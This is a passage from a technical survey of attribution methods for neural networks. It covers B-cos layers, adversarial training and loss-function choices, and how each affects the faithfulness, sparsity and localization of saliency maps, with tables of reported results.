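| Film reviews | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| Hate speech | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

Comparing the two models is unreliable because the fall in probability depends on how confident each model is. The last two columns give a fairer test because they cover the same model. The built-in attribution leads by 5 to 15 points in those columns.

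A text version of the grid pointing game joins passages from different classes and measures how much positive attribution falls on the right passage. The built-in attribution scored 87.9% on news and 77.6% on hate speech, compared with 84.5% and 67.2% for the best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT. On film reviews it scored 70.3%, slightly below the best post-hoc score of 71.3%.

Alignment explains only part of these gains. On the masking test, the hate-speech model scored 57.2 with B = 1 and all the other changes in place, and 59.7 with B = 1.5. An ordinary BERT scored 44.9 with the same calculation. On the passage test, the corresponding scores were 70.2%, 77.6% and 70.2%. Most of the improvement on the masking test therefore came from removing biases and changing the classifier and its loss, while the improvement on the passage test came from alignment.

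A large B also made the model rely on fewer words, which strengthened its bias toward classifying text containing the word "black" as toxic. In the hate-speech data, 49% of the test examples containing that word were labeled toxic. Ordinary BERT classified 53% of them as toxic, while B-cos BERT classified 57% as toxic at B = 1.5 and 74% at B = 2.5. The readable attributions that B-cos BERT provides may still help someone notice such a bias.

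Wang and colleagues found that computing the built-in attributions was at least nine times as fast as strong post-hoc methods and used at most an eighth of the memory. All three models are small by current standards, with roughly 66 to 125 million parameters, and none generates text. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much time and memory B-cos layers would need in a large generative model.

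### Graph networks

A graph network processes nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node adds up the values of its neighbours and passes the total through a small network. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) replaces those small networks with B-cos layers. Since adding is linear, the prediction still equals one matrix times the input, which gives an exact contribution for each feature of each node.

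The table shows the F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1. For tasks where the relevant nodes are known, it also shows how much the highest-scoring nodes overlap with them, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison methods are IG, a post-hoc method designed for graphs, and another self-explaining network.

| Task | F1, ordinary | F1, B-cos | Overlap, best comparison | Overlap, B-cos |
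|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern planted in a random graph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Halogen type and ring position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Activity against lung cancer cells | 0.80 | 0.72 | – | – |
| HIV inhibition | 0.79 | 0.73 | – | – |

The overlap gains are large, and an explanation takes about 1 millisecond, compared with 61 to 78 milliseconds for IG. But the loss of 6 to 8 points on the two drug-screening tasks matters more than the perfect scores on constructed tasks, because real applications look more like drug screening. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that overlap with known nodes measures plausibility, but they regard faithfulness as established by construction because the contributions add up exactly to the prediction.

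### Whether an exact summary explains the decision

As Bach and colleagues warned, attributions can sum exactly to the output and still be wrong. For any function F and any nonzero input x, the weights F(x)·xᵢ/‖x‖² give the correct output when multiplied by the input. The resulting attributions split the output in proportion to the squared inputs and contain no information about F beyond its output at x. The table applies this split and two others to the B-cos neuron from the start of the section, with weights (1, 0), B = 2 and input (3, 4).

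| Score | First input (3) | Second input (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Input×Gradient | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Split by squared input | 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.8 |
| Fall in output when set to zero | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

All three attributions satisfy completeness, but B-cos scores the second input differently from the other two. Setting that input to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3, because (3, 0) points in the same direction as the weights. The second input therefore suppresses the output, yet its B-cos contribution is zero. The suppression happens through the cosine factor, which the B-cos calculation treats as fixed, much as direct logit attribution treats a normalization scale. Input×Gradient also differentiates the cosine factor, so it gives the second input a negative score. IG with a zero baseline gives the same scores as Input×Gradient here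 because doubling the input doubles the output. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) proves that the gradient of a differentiable classifier is always faithful in a local, qualitative sense. W(x) lacks this guarantee whenever it differs from the gradient.

In trained networks, however, the gradient has done worse than the built-in attribution. When Wang and colleagues used Input×Gradient instead on their hate-speech model, the masking score fell from 59.7 to 44.9 and the passage score from 77.6% to 53.6%. The gradient measures the effect of very small changes, while these tests mask whole words or compare whole passages.

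Groß and colleagues argue that a B-cos matrix is more meaningful than an arbitrary exact split because alignment ties its entries to patterns the network has learned to respond to. This is a good reason to prefer the matrix for finding the evidence a network used, but a weaker reason to trust it for judging what would have changed the decision. If the second input in the table recorded a protected characteristic, such as age, its attribution would be zero even though a higher value would lower the output.

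Sarpong and Commey describe work in which researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data while LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gave harmless-looking explanations. B-cos attributions do not have this weakness because they come directly from the calculation on the real input, but they could still fail to show an influence that acts only through the matrix.

The halogen task shows a similar gap in a trained network. The positions of the two halogens on the ring determine part of the label, and only the links between atoms encode those positions. The links affect the prediction by changing the matrix, but contributions are assigned to the atoms. So the map can correctly mark both halogens and the ring without showing that their arrangement mattered.

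*FaCT* (2025) divides the calculation into smaller steps by combining B-cos layers with a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activity as a few active "concepts". Contributions can then be traced from pixels to concepts and from concepts to the logit, and both sets add up exactly. A user can see, for example, that a wheel concept supplied much of the evidence for a car and which pixels activated that concept. But which concepts are active still depends on the input, so predicting the network's output without the wheel requires running it again.

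## Adversarial training

B-cos layers make a network's weights line up with its input. Adversarial training has a similar effect on an ordinary network but changes only the training examples. Engineers developed it as a defence against image alterations that are too small for a person to notice but can make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. A network trained on such altered images is harder to fool. In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues reported the unexpected benefit that these networks' gradient maps matched human perception much better than those of ordinary networks.

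### The objective and its steps

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here E is the average over training images x with classes y, θ denotes the network's weights, L is the loss, and δ is the alteration, which can change each pixel by at most ε.

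Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the usual approach is to approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random alteration within the limit and computes the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel. It then moves each pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any change that exceeds ε or leaves the valid range of brightness. After several rounds, the network takes an ordinary training step on the altered image. A faster version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

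### From small attacks to sparse gradients

A linear classifier shows why this affects attributions. Let F(x) = w · x + b, with y = 1 for one class and y = −1 for the other. The margin yF(x) is positive when the answer is correct. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε does the most damage by moving every pixel against the sign of its weight, which gives

worst-case margin = yF(x) − ε Σ |wᵢ|

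Suppose that images of the first class have one bright pixel of value 1 and 100 faint pixels of value 0.1, and that images of the other class have the same values with the opposite sign. One classifier puts a weight of 1 on the bright pixel, and another puts a weight of 0.1 on each faint pixel. Both have a margin of 1, but their absolute weights sum to 1 and 10. An attack that changes each pixel by up to ε = 0.05 therefore lowers the first margin to 0.95 and the second to 0.5. Training against this attack favours the first classifier and thus a sparse gradient map, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights.

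This effect depends on how we limit the attack. If the limit applies to the overall length of δ (an ℓ2 attack) instead of to each pixel (an ℓ∞ attack), the margin falls by ε times the length of w. Both classifiers have weights of length 1, so their margins fall equally and training does not favor the sparse one.

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, carried the argument over to deep networks with a first-order approximation. For small δ, L(x + δ) is close to L(x) + δ · ∇L(x), and the worst case is then

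L(x) + ε Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

with an error that shrinks like ε². Adversarial training is thus roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute slopes. The penalty falls on the slopes of the loss, however, and attribution uses the slopes of the logit. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss is the slope of the logit times the probability of the wrong class, ignoring signs. The pressure is therefore weak on images that the network classifies confidently.

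### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They studied the networks that minimize

average loss + average worst-case shift + (λ/2) Σⱼ (aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²)

The shift is how far an alteration within ε can push the output towards the wrong class. The last term is weight decay, where wⱼ and aⱼ are the input and output weights of hidden neuron j.

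The theorem covers two classes and a loss that changes at a limited rate, as cross-entropy does. It assumes that the probability density of each class is continuous and that every possible input has some chance of occurring. It also assumes that some function within reach of infinitely wide networks attains the lowest expected loss. The numbers of training examples and neurons then grow without limit while ε and λ shrink at matched rates. For instance, n examples can go with n neurons and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). Under these conditions, a subsequence of the solutions converges to a classifier that has the lowest expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimizes

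E[ Σ |∂F/∂xᵢ| ] + α · complexity

where α is the limit of λ/ε, and the complexity of a function is the least weight decay needed to represent it. In other words, the training picks out a classifier with small and preferably sparse gradients from among those that are equally good at the task.

The objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses, which do not include cross-entropy. Lunk and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar results on CIFAR-10. The theorem describes optimal or near-optimal solutions, which real training may not find, and it does not directly cover deep networks.

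According to Lunk and colleagues, however, the penalty favours a gradient of exactly zero at many data points, and a sparse gradient only near the boundary between the classes. A gradient map of a typical image would then be blank, which is the same saturation problem as before.

In experiments with deeper networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarial training made the gradients sparser and their absolute sum much lower, even when ε was so small that accuracy barely changed. On one of the sparsity measures, neither weight decay nor training against ℓ2 attacks increased sparsity, which is what the linear case predicts.

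### Gradients that resemble the image

Sparsity does not explain why the maps look like the photographed object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define the robustness ρ(x) of a decision as the length of the smallest alteration that changes it. For a linear classifier without a bias,

ρ(x) = |w · x| / ‖w‖

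For the image (3, 4), weights of (1, 0) give a robustness of 3. Weights of (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the image, give 5, the highest possible value. The most robust linear classifier for an image is therefore one whose gradient looks like that image.

For other networks, Etmann and colleagues replace w with the gradient and call the right-hand side the alignment. In a ReLU network without biases, the alignment still equals a linear estimate of robustness if the gradient is taken of the difference between the logits of the predicted class and its closest rival. Biases add a term that weakens this relationship.

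They tested this by fine-tuning ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss. This penalty makes a network more robust without using adversarial examples. Networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment, but within a single network they found no correlation between an image's robustness and its alignment. On handwritten digits, the correlation for individual images was strong, probably because a network for such a simple task is closer to linear. The theory therefore explains a trend across ImageNet networks, but a user can't rely on it to decide which maps to trust.

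Alignment is also a poor proxy for faithfulness. Etmann and colleagues note that it depends on how pixels are encoded and, like Input×Gradient, gives too little weight to black regions.

### Cleaner maps

There is strong evidence that adversarial training makes gradient maps look cleaner. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is near 0 when attribution is spread evenly and near 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of it. It also hypothesized that ℓ∞ adversarial training gives much sparser attributions than a direct penalty on absolute weights at similar accuracy.

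Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. The block blurs each feature map A with a fixed Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result back:

output = A + mix(blur(A))

They placed it after the first convolutional or residual block, where it helped stability most. The table covers Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Lower is better for output instability, and higher is better for ROAD, the deletion test that fills in missing pixels.

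| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Gini index, gradient | Output instability, gradient | ROAD, gradient | ROAD, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Fashion MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Fashion MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
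| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Imagenette, with smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which network produced which map. The students rated, from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with smoothing. Comparing the maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed version the most comprehensible, 27% the adversarial one without smoothing and 15% the ordinary one.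 Some participants described the adversarial maps without smoothing as sharp but incomplete.

The students also rated how much each map made them trust the classification, with averages of 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. The networks with the higher ratings were about 10 percentage points less accurate on both datasets, so plausible maps can lead people to trust a less accurate network.

### Stability

Adversarial training makes attribution maps more stable by some measures but not others. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise that left the decision unchanged, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary ones, and smoothing reduced the change further. But output instability, which compares the change in a map with the change in the logits, increased on all three datasets. They conclude that adversarial training can leave explanations brittle, because a map may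 change noticeably while the logits barely change.

I'm not sure that this deserves to be called brittleness in every case.

Adversarial training is meant to keep the logits stable, so the ratio of map change to logit change can rise even when the maps become more stable. Suppose that before adversarial training, noise changes the logits by 2 units and the map by 10%, a ratio of 5% per unit. If noise changes the logits by 0.5 units and the map by 5% after training, the ratio rises to 10% per unit, although the map changes half as much. Smoothing reduced the measured instability on Fashion MNIST and Imagenette but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

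Gong and colleagues tested how stable attribution maps are across training runs. They swapped 10% of the training data, changed the random seed and compared the maps of the two resulting networks. Adversarial training made the maps more alike and harder to manipulate with small changes to the image.

### Testing faithfulness by retraining

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted the remove-and-retrain test to ask whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. Their DiffROAR test ranks the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient and trains two new networks. One sees only the top k% of pixels and the other only the bottom k%:

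DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with top k% − accuracy with bottom k%

A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients carry more information about the class.

Ordinary ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was below 40%. Adversarially trained ResNets had positive scores, which grew with the strength of the attack. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary fully connected networks already had positive scores, and adversarial training raised them by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points at k = 10%.

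Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found a similar pattern with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They removed either the most or the least important pixels, retrained, and compared the result with a random ranking. With one exception, scores rose with attack strength and fell almost steadily as accuracy rose. The exception was the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks when they removed the least important pixels. Input×Gradient did better than the plain gradient, so the choice of method still mattered after adversarial training.

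Both studies are limited by their use of retraining, because the new networks may use different information from the original one and the shape of the mask may reveal the class.

Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD scores, which do not require retraining, and their results are less favourable. Adversarial training improved the IG score on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but both methods did slightly worse on Fashion MNIST. Smoothing then lowered the IG score on two of the three datasets. These comparisons are also uncertain because the networks differ in confidence and in how they respond to altered images.

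### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image determined its class. Each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a meaningless square pattern. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were using the digit.

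The gradients of the ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of the ordinary networks also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for the problem that the gradient highlights places where evidence appears in other images, as well as where it appears in the image being explained.

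Leakage can be proved to occur in a simplified version of the task, where each image has d blocks and one of the first d/2 carries the signal. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large in all of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the rest. In an experiment with ten blocks of one number each, an ordinary network gave equal weight to all five possible positions, while an adversarially trained one picked out the correct position.

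Input×Gradient would have solved the last example without any change in training, because the four empty positions hold zeros, but it would not solve BlockMNIST, where the meaningless pattern has nonzero pixels.

The BlockMNIST experiment is the best evidence here that adversarial training helps a gradient map mark what the network used, because it tested this directly by blanking the pattern. The ordinary network's gradient correctly showed that a small change to the pattern would move the logit slightly. The network may have had this sensitivity because it had learned to detect digits in that position. Adversarial training removed the sensitivity, so the same formula produced a more useful map.

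### Off-manifold robustness

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, often pictured by researchers as a thin curved surface called the data manifold. Turning the head of a dog in a photograph moves the image along the surface, while adding static moves it off. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to this surface than those for ordinary networks. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports that the share of the gradient pointing along the surface was 0.68 for an adversarially trained network and 0.31 for an ordinary one.

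Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offered an explanation based on the ratio

E[(F(x + u_off) − F(x))²] / E[(F(x + u) − F(x))²]

where u is random noise and u_off is the part of it that points off the surface. A low ratio means that the network mostly ignores changes that leave the surface. They proved that for very small noise, the ratio equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. With a gradient of (3, 1) and a surface that runs along the first axis, both are 1/10.

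Their account of how training lowers this ratio is informal. A penalty on sensitivity acts equally in all directions, but the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. Sensitivity off the surface does little for accuracy, so training can remove it cheaply. (This picture differs from the setting of Lunk and colleagues, whose theorem assumes that every input can occur.)

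Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks, ten random seeds and several kinds of robust training. They compared each gradient with one from a diffusion model, a generator of realistic images, using a measure of visual similarity. Three regimes emerged:

- With little robust training, networks were accurate but more sensitive off the surface than along it, and their gradients looked like noise.
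- With a moderate amount, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same, and the gradients looked most natural.
- With too much, sensitivity along the surface fell as well, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients looked less natural again.

The comparison with a diffusion model measures whether a gradient looks like a real image feature, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A second experiment by Srinivas and colleagues gives more direct evidence of what the network uses. They added a meaningless letter A to images of digits and found that a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than an ordinary network was.

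### Choosing other penalties

The first-order argument also works in reverse, so a designer can choose a penalty on the gradient and derive the attack that produces it. Gong and colleagues did this for two penalties besides the sum of absolute slopes. A group penalty sums the gradient's length within each patch, which favours maps that highlight a few whole patches. An "elastic net" adds a penalty on squared slopes, which should make the maps more stable. The table shows results for EfficientNet classifiers on Imagenette.

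| Training | DiffROAR | Gini index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.81% | 46.53% | 89.04% |
| Absolute slopes, ε = 0.01 | 2.95% | 56.73% | 90.46% |
| Absolute slopes, ε = 0.05 | 2.12% | 62.04% | 84.13% |
| Absolute slopes, ε = 0.10 | 1.97% | 65.53% | 78.85% |
| Patch groups, ε = 0.10 | 2.57% | 50.07% | 86.83% |
| Patch groups, ε = 1.00 | 0.40% | 52.70% | 83.80% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 3.24% | 57.35% | 87.67% |

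As ε rises in the rows for absolute slopes, the maps become sparser but the DiffROAR score falls. Sparsity is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness, even among networks trained in the same way. The trend conflicts with the results of Shah and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, who found that stronger attacks gave better scores. Gong and colleagues used one-step attacks in their main experiments, which may explain some of the difference.

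Adding the penalty directly to the loss, without adversarial examples, did not produce structured maps. This approach is nearly equivalent to adversarial training in theory, so the results probably differ because one is easier to optimize than the other.

Gong and colleagues also used a weighted penalty to move a bird classifier's gradients towards where experts looked. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the gradient and gaze maps rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%.

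### Tuning the attack on skin images

In medical imaging, attack strength can affect what a map appears to show. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks on 2,400 photographs of three kinds of skin lesion, using ℓ2 attacks of different strengths (ε). The gradient maps were usually clearest with ε between 3 and 5, though the best value varied from image to image, and they became very noisy from about ε = 8. The most informative Grad-CAM maps came from the network trained with ε = 1.5, and the most informative occlusion maps came from the one trained with ε = 4.5.

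All the maps were judged by eye, which makes it risky to tune ε by them. For one lesion, the map at ε = 1 mainly highlighted hairs, and stronger adversarial training moved the highlight to the lesion. If the network at ε = 1 really did rely on hairs, its map was a useful warning. Someone who picks ε because the map looks medically sensible is selecting for plausibility, and needs to test separately whether the chosen network has stopped using the hairs. Models that differed only in their random seed also gave visibly different maps.

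### Accuracy and compute

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained networks against attacks of several strengths and measured their accuracy on unaltered images. A ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.5% to 93.4% with training against their weakest ℓ∞ attack, and to 86.3% with one eight times as strong. The losses were larger on datasets with more classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.4% and 54.4%, respectively.

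How much adversarial training reduces accuracy depends heavily on the set-up. On Imagenette, the mildest training used by Gong and colleagues did not reduce accuracy, while the training used by Bhusal and colleagues reduced it by 25.5 points. Margeloiu and colleagues recovered about 3 points on the skin images by retraining the later layers in the ordinary way, but accuracy stayed below that of an ordinary network. The retraining also made the maps less noisy.

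Adversarial training takes more compute with each attack step, because every step needs a forward and a backward pass. Standard training needs one such pair of passes per update. Margeloiu and colleagues used seven attack steps, which raises this to about eight pairs, and Bhusal and colleagues used 40 on the two smaller datasets, which raises it to about 41. A one-step attack roughly doubles the training compute. The finished network takes no more compute to run than one trained the standard way.

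### A different network

The main objection to using adversarial training to improve attribution is that it changes which features the network uses. A clean attribution map of the adversarially trained network therefore doesn't explain the original network any better.

Zhang and Zhu's experiments support the premise. They took photographs that a network classified correctly, used style transfer to replace the textures while keeping the shapes, and counted how many the network still classified correctly. As a control, they included an undertrained ordinary network with accuracy similar to that of the adversarially trained networks.

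| Training | Caltech-256 | Caltech-256, new textures | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet, new textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% | 17% | 72% | 7% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 69% | 10% | 60% | 7% |
| Adversarial, weakest attack | 79% | 22% | 69% | 18% |
| Adversarial, eight times stronger | 66% | 20% | 54% | 19% |

The adversarially trained networks handled the new textures better despite their lower accuracy on the originals. The control shows that lower accuracy alone does not have this effect. The adversarially trained networks seem to rely more on shape and less on texture, which is consistent with their maps following the contours of objects.

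The networks on BlockMNIST agreed on almost every image and still had different gradients, so nobody should use an adversarially trained network to explain the decisions of an ordinary one, even if the two nearly always agree. This objection does not apply if the adversarially trained network is the one in use, because its maps then describe the right network. The question in that case is whether the change in features is acceptable.

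Adversarial training may not suit some tasks. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that diagnosis depends more on small changes in texture than ordinary object recognition does. Training that discourages a network from using fine texture could make it ignore medically useful evidence along with the noise. However, a network that relies on shapes people can see is easier to check, even if the attribution method is no more accurate.

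### Language models

All the attribution experiments above used image classifiers, and Bhusal and colleagues list transformers as a next step. Lunk and colleagues mention that adversarial training is still relevant as a defence for large language models, but text needs a different kind of attack because a word cannot change by a small amount. One option is to alter the list of numbers that encodes each token.

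Limiting the change to each number separately would then favour gradients that are sparse in individual numbers but could still be spread over every word. Limiting the length of the change to each token corresponds to the group penalty of Gong and colleagues, with one group per token, and would favour gradients concentrated on a few words. This prediction rests on the same first-order approximation as the image results. It concerns only sparsity, and the Imagenette scores are a reason not to assume that sparser gradients would also be more faithful.

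## Loss functions, classification heads and explanation penalties

Adversarial training affects every layer of a network, but the choice of loss function can also change attributions a great deal, even when training adjusts only the last layer. That layer, the classification head, turns the final activations of the rest of the network (the backbone) into one logit per class.

### What softmax leaves undetermined

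Most classifiers turn their logits z into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for the correct class. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so neither the probabilities nor the loss change. In a linear head, adding one vector v to every class's weights has exactly this effect. Each logit rises by v · a, where a is the list of activations.

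Suppose that the activations are (1, 1) and that two classes have weights (2, 0) and (0, 1). The logits are 2 and 1, and the first class has a probability of 0.73. Adding (0, 5) to both sets of weights gives (2, 5) and (0, 6), which changes the logits to 7 and 6 but leaves the probability at 0.73. However, Input×Gradient, applied to the activations for the first class's logit, changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5). The second activation counts against the first class in both versions, because its weight is larger by 1 for the second class. Yet the attributions make it look irrelevant before the change and like the main evidence for the first class afterward.

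Completeness does not help choose between the two explanations, since each sums to its own logit. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues built two heads with identical predictions for a real image network and explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The localization score, the share of positive attribution in the correct cell of an image grid, was 65.7% for one head and 11.9% for the other.

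Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the classifier unchanged but adds the gradient of g to every gradient map. The gradients can therefore take any form without affecting any decision. They suggest that ordinary gradient maps still show some structure because the logits of a softmax classifier also contain an implicit model of what each class's images look like, and this model roughly matches the real images.

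In training, however, the starting weights and the weight decay determine the shift. Under plain gradient descent, the cross-entropy updates to the different classes' weights sum to zero, so the average weight vector stays where it started unless weight decay shrinks it. With an average of zero, the weights in the example would be (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5), and the first class would receive the scores (1, −0.5). These scores measure evidence relative to the average class, which is a reasonable convention, but the loss does not require it.

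### Binary cross-entropy

Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It passes each logit through σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and adds up the losses over all classes:

L = −Σ_c [ t_c log σ(z_c) + (1 − t_c) log(1 − σ(z_c)) ]

where t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the first class is correct, the logits 2 and 1 give a loss of 1.44, while 7 and 6 give 6.00. Shifting all the logits upward now costs accuracy on the absent classes, so the loss distinguishes between the two heads. Zero also acquires a fixed meaning, because a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of ½ that the class is present.

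Gairola and colleagues tested both losses on ResNet-50 backbones pretrained in different ways. DINO, MoCov2 and BYOL learn from images without labels, and CLIP learns from images with captions. They froze each backbone and trained only a linear head on ImageNet. The table shows the localization of the LRP maps and the accuracy with each loss.

| Backbone | Localization, softmax | Localization, binary | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, binary |
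|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% | 67.5% | 66.9% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | – | – |
| Trained with labels | 9% | 32% | 75.5% | 75.6% |

The backbone is the same within each row, so the head alone accounts for the difference. Networks with B-cos layers, which favour weights that line up with the input, depended on the loss even more. Changing the loss raised the localization score of the built-in maps from 15% to 87% in a B-cos ResNet-50 trained with labels, and raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 73.7%. Weight alignment evidently does not produce well-localized maps without a suitable loss.

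For vision transformers, switching to binary cross-entropy changed accuracy from 73.2% to 72.8% with labels, from 77.2% to 77.6% with DINO, and from 76.3% to 75.1% with MoCov3. Localization rose by 15.7, 11.7 and 4.4 percentage points, in the same order, with an attribution method that passes relevance back through the attention layers. The gains were smaller with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, at 0.4, 4.8 and 3.3 points.

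Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient both improved on the conventional ResNet trained with labels, but not consistently on those trained without labels. Gairola and colleagues attribute Input×Gradient's failure to shattered gradients and suggest that Grad-CAM fails because it tends to highlight the background in networks trained without labels.

A larger head can improve both accuracy and localization, depending on the type of layer. With a three-layer B-cos head on the conventional DINO backbone, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1%, and the localization of Integrated Gradients (IG) rose from 70% to 89%. Ordinary three-layer heads also raised accuracy but often lowered localization on ImageNet. A three-layer head holds about a tenth of the network's parameters, so training one takes much less compute than retraining the backbone.

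### How much localization says about faithfulness

The localization score differed by more than 50 points between the two equivalent heads, even though every prediction was the same, so a higher score cannot by itself show that a map explains the decision better. Each map may have been faithful to its own logit, but the logits differed in a part that does not affect which class wins.

Deleting inputs does not fully resolve this. In the worked example, setting the second activation to zero leaves the first logit unchanged in the original head and lowers it by 5 in the shifted one, as the two sets of scores predict. Both explanations would therefore pass a test based on falls in the logit, such as the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), even though the probability of the first class rises from 0.73 to 0.88 in both heads.

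A better argument for binary cross-entropy is that it ties each logit to the presence of its class, so positive attribution counts towards that presence. The loss also penalises high logits for absent classes. This makes the maps more specific to a class, which the grid test measures.

The gains on other measurements were smaller or less consistent. On single photographs with boxes around the objects, the same relevance method for vision transformers gained 0.2 to 1.1 points over all box sizes, compared with 4.4 to 15.7 points on grids. When Gairola and colleagues deleted the least important pixels first, binary cross-entropy made the predictions of conventional ResNets consistently more stable only for LRP, and results for the other methods were mixed. As in other incremental-deletion tests, a difference in confidence between the two heads may have affected the results.

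The experiment also changes the whole loss, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shift invariance. Gairola and colleagues hypothesize that shift invariance causes the poor softmax maps, and their two equivalent heads show that a shift can be large enough to affect the maps. But binary cross-entropy also changes how strongly training pushes down the score of each wrong class. Subtracting the average weight vector from a trained softmax head and measuring localization again would help separate the two effects.

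### Logits or probabilities

One way to avoid the problem is to attribute the probability instead of the logit, because softmax cancels any shift. In the example, the first class's probability has slopes (0.39, −0.20) for both heads, and the negative second slope correctly marks the second activation as evidence against the class.

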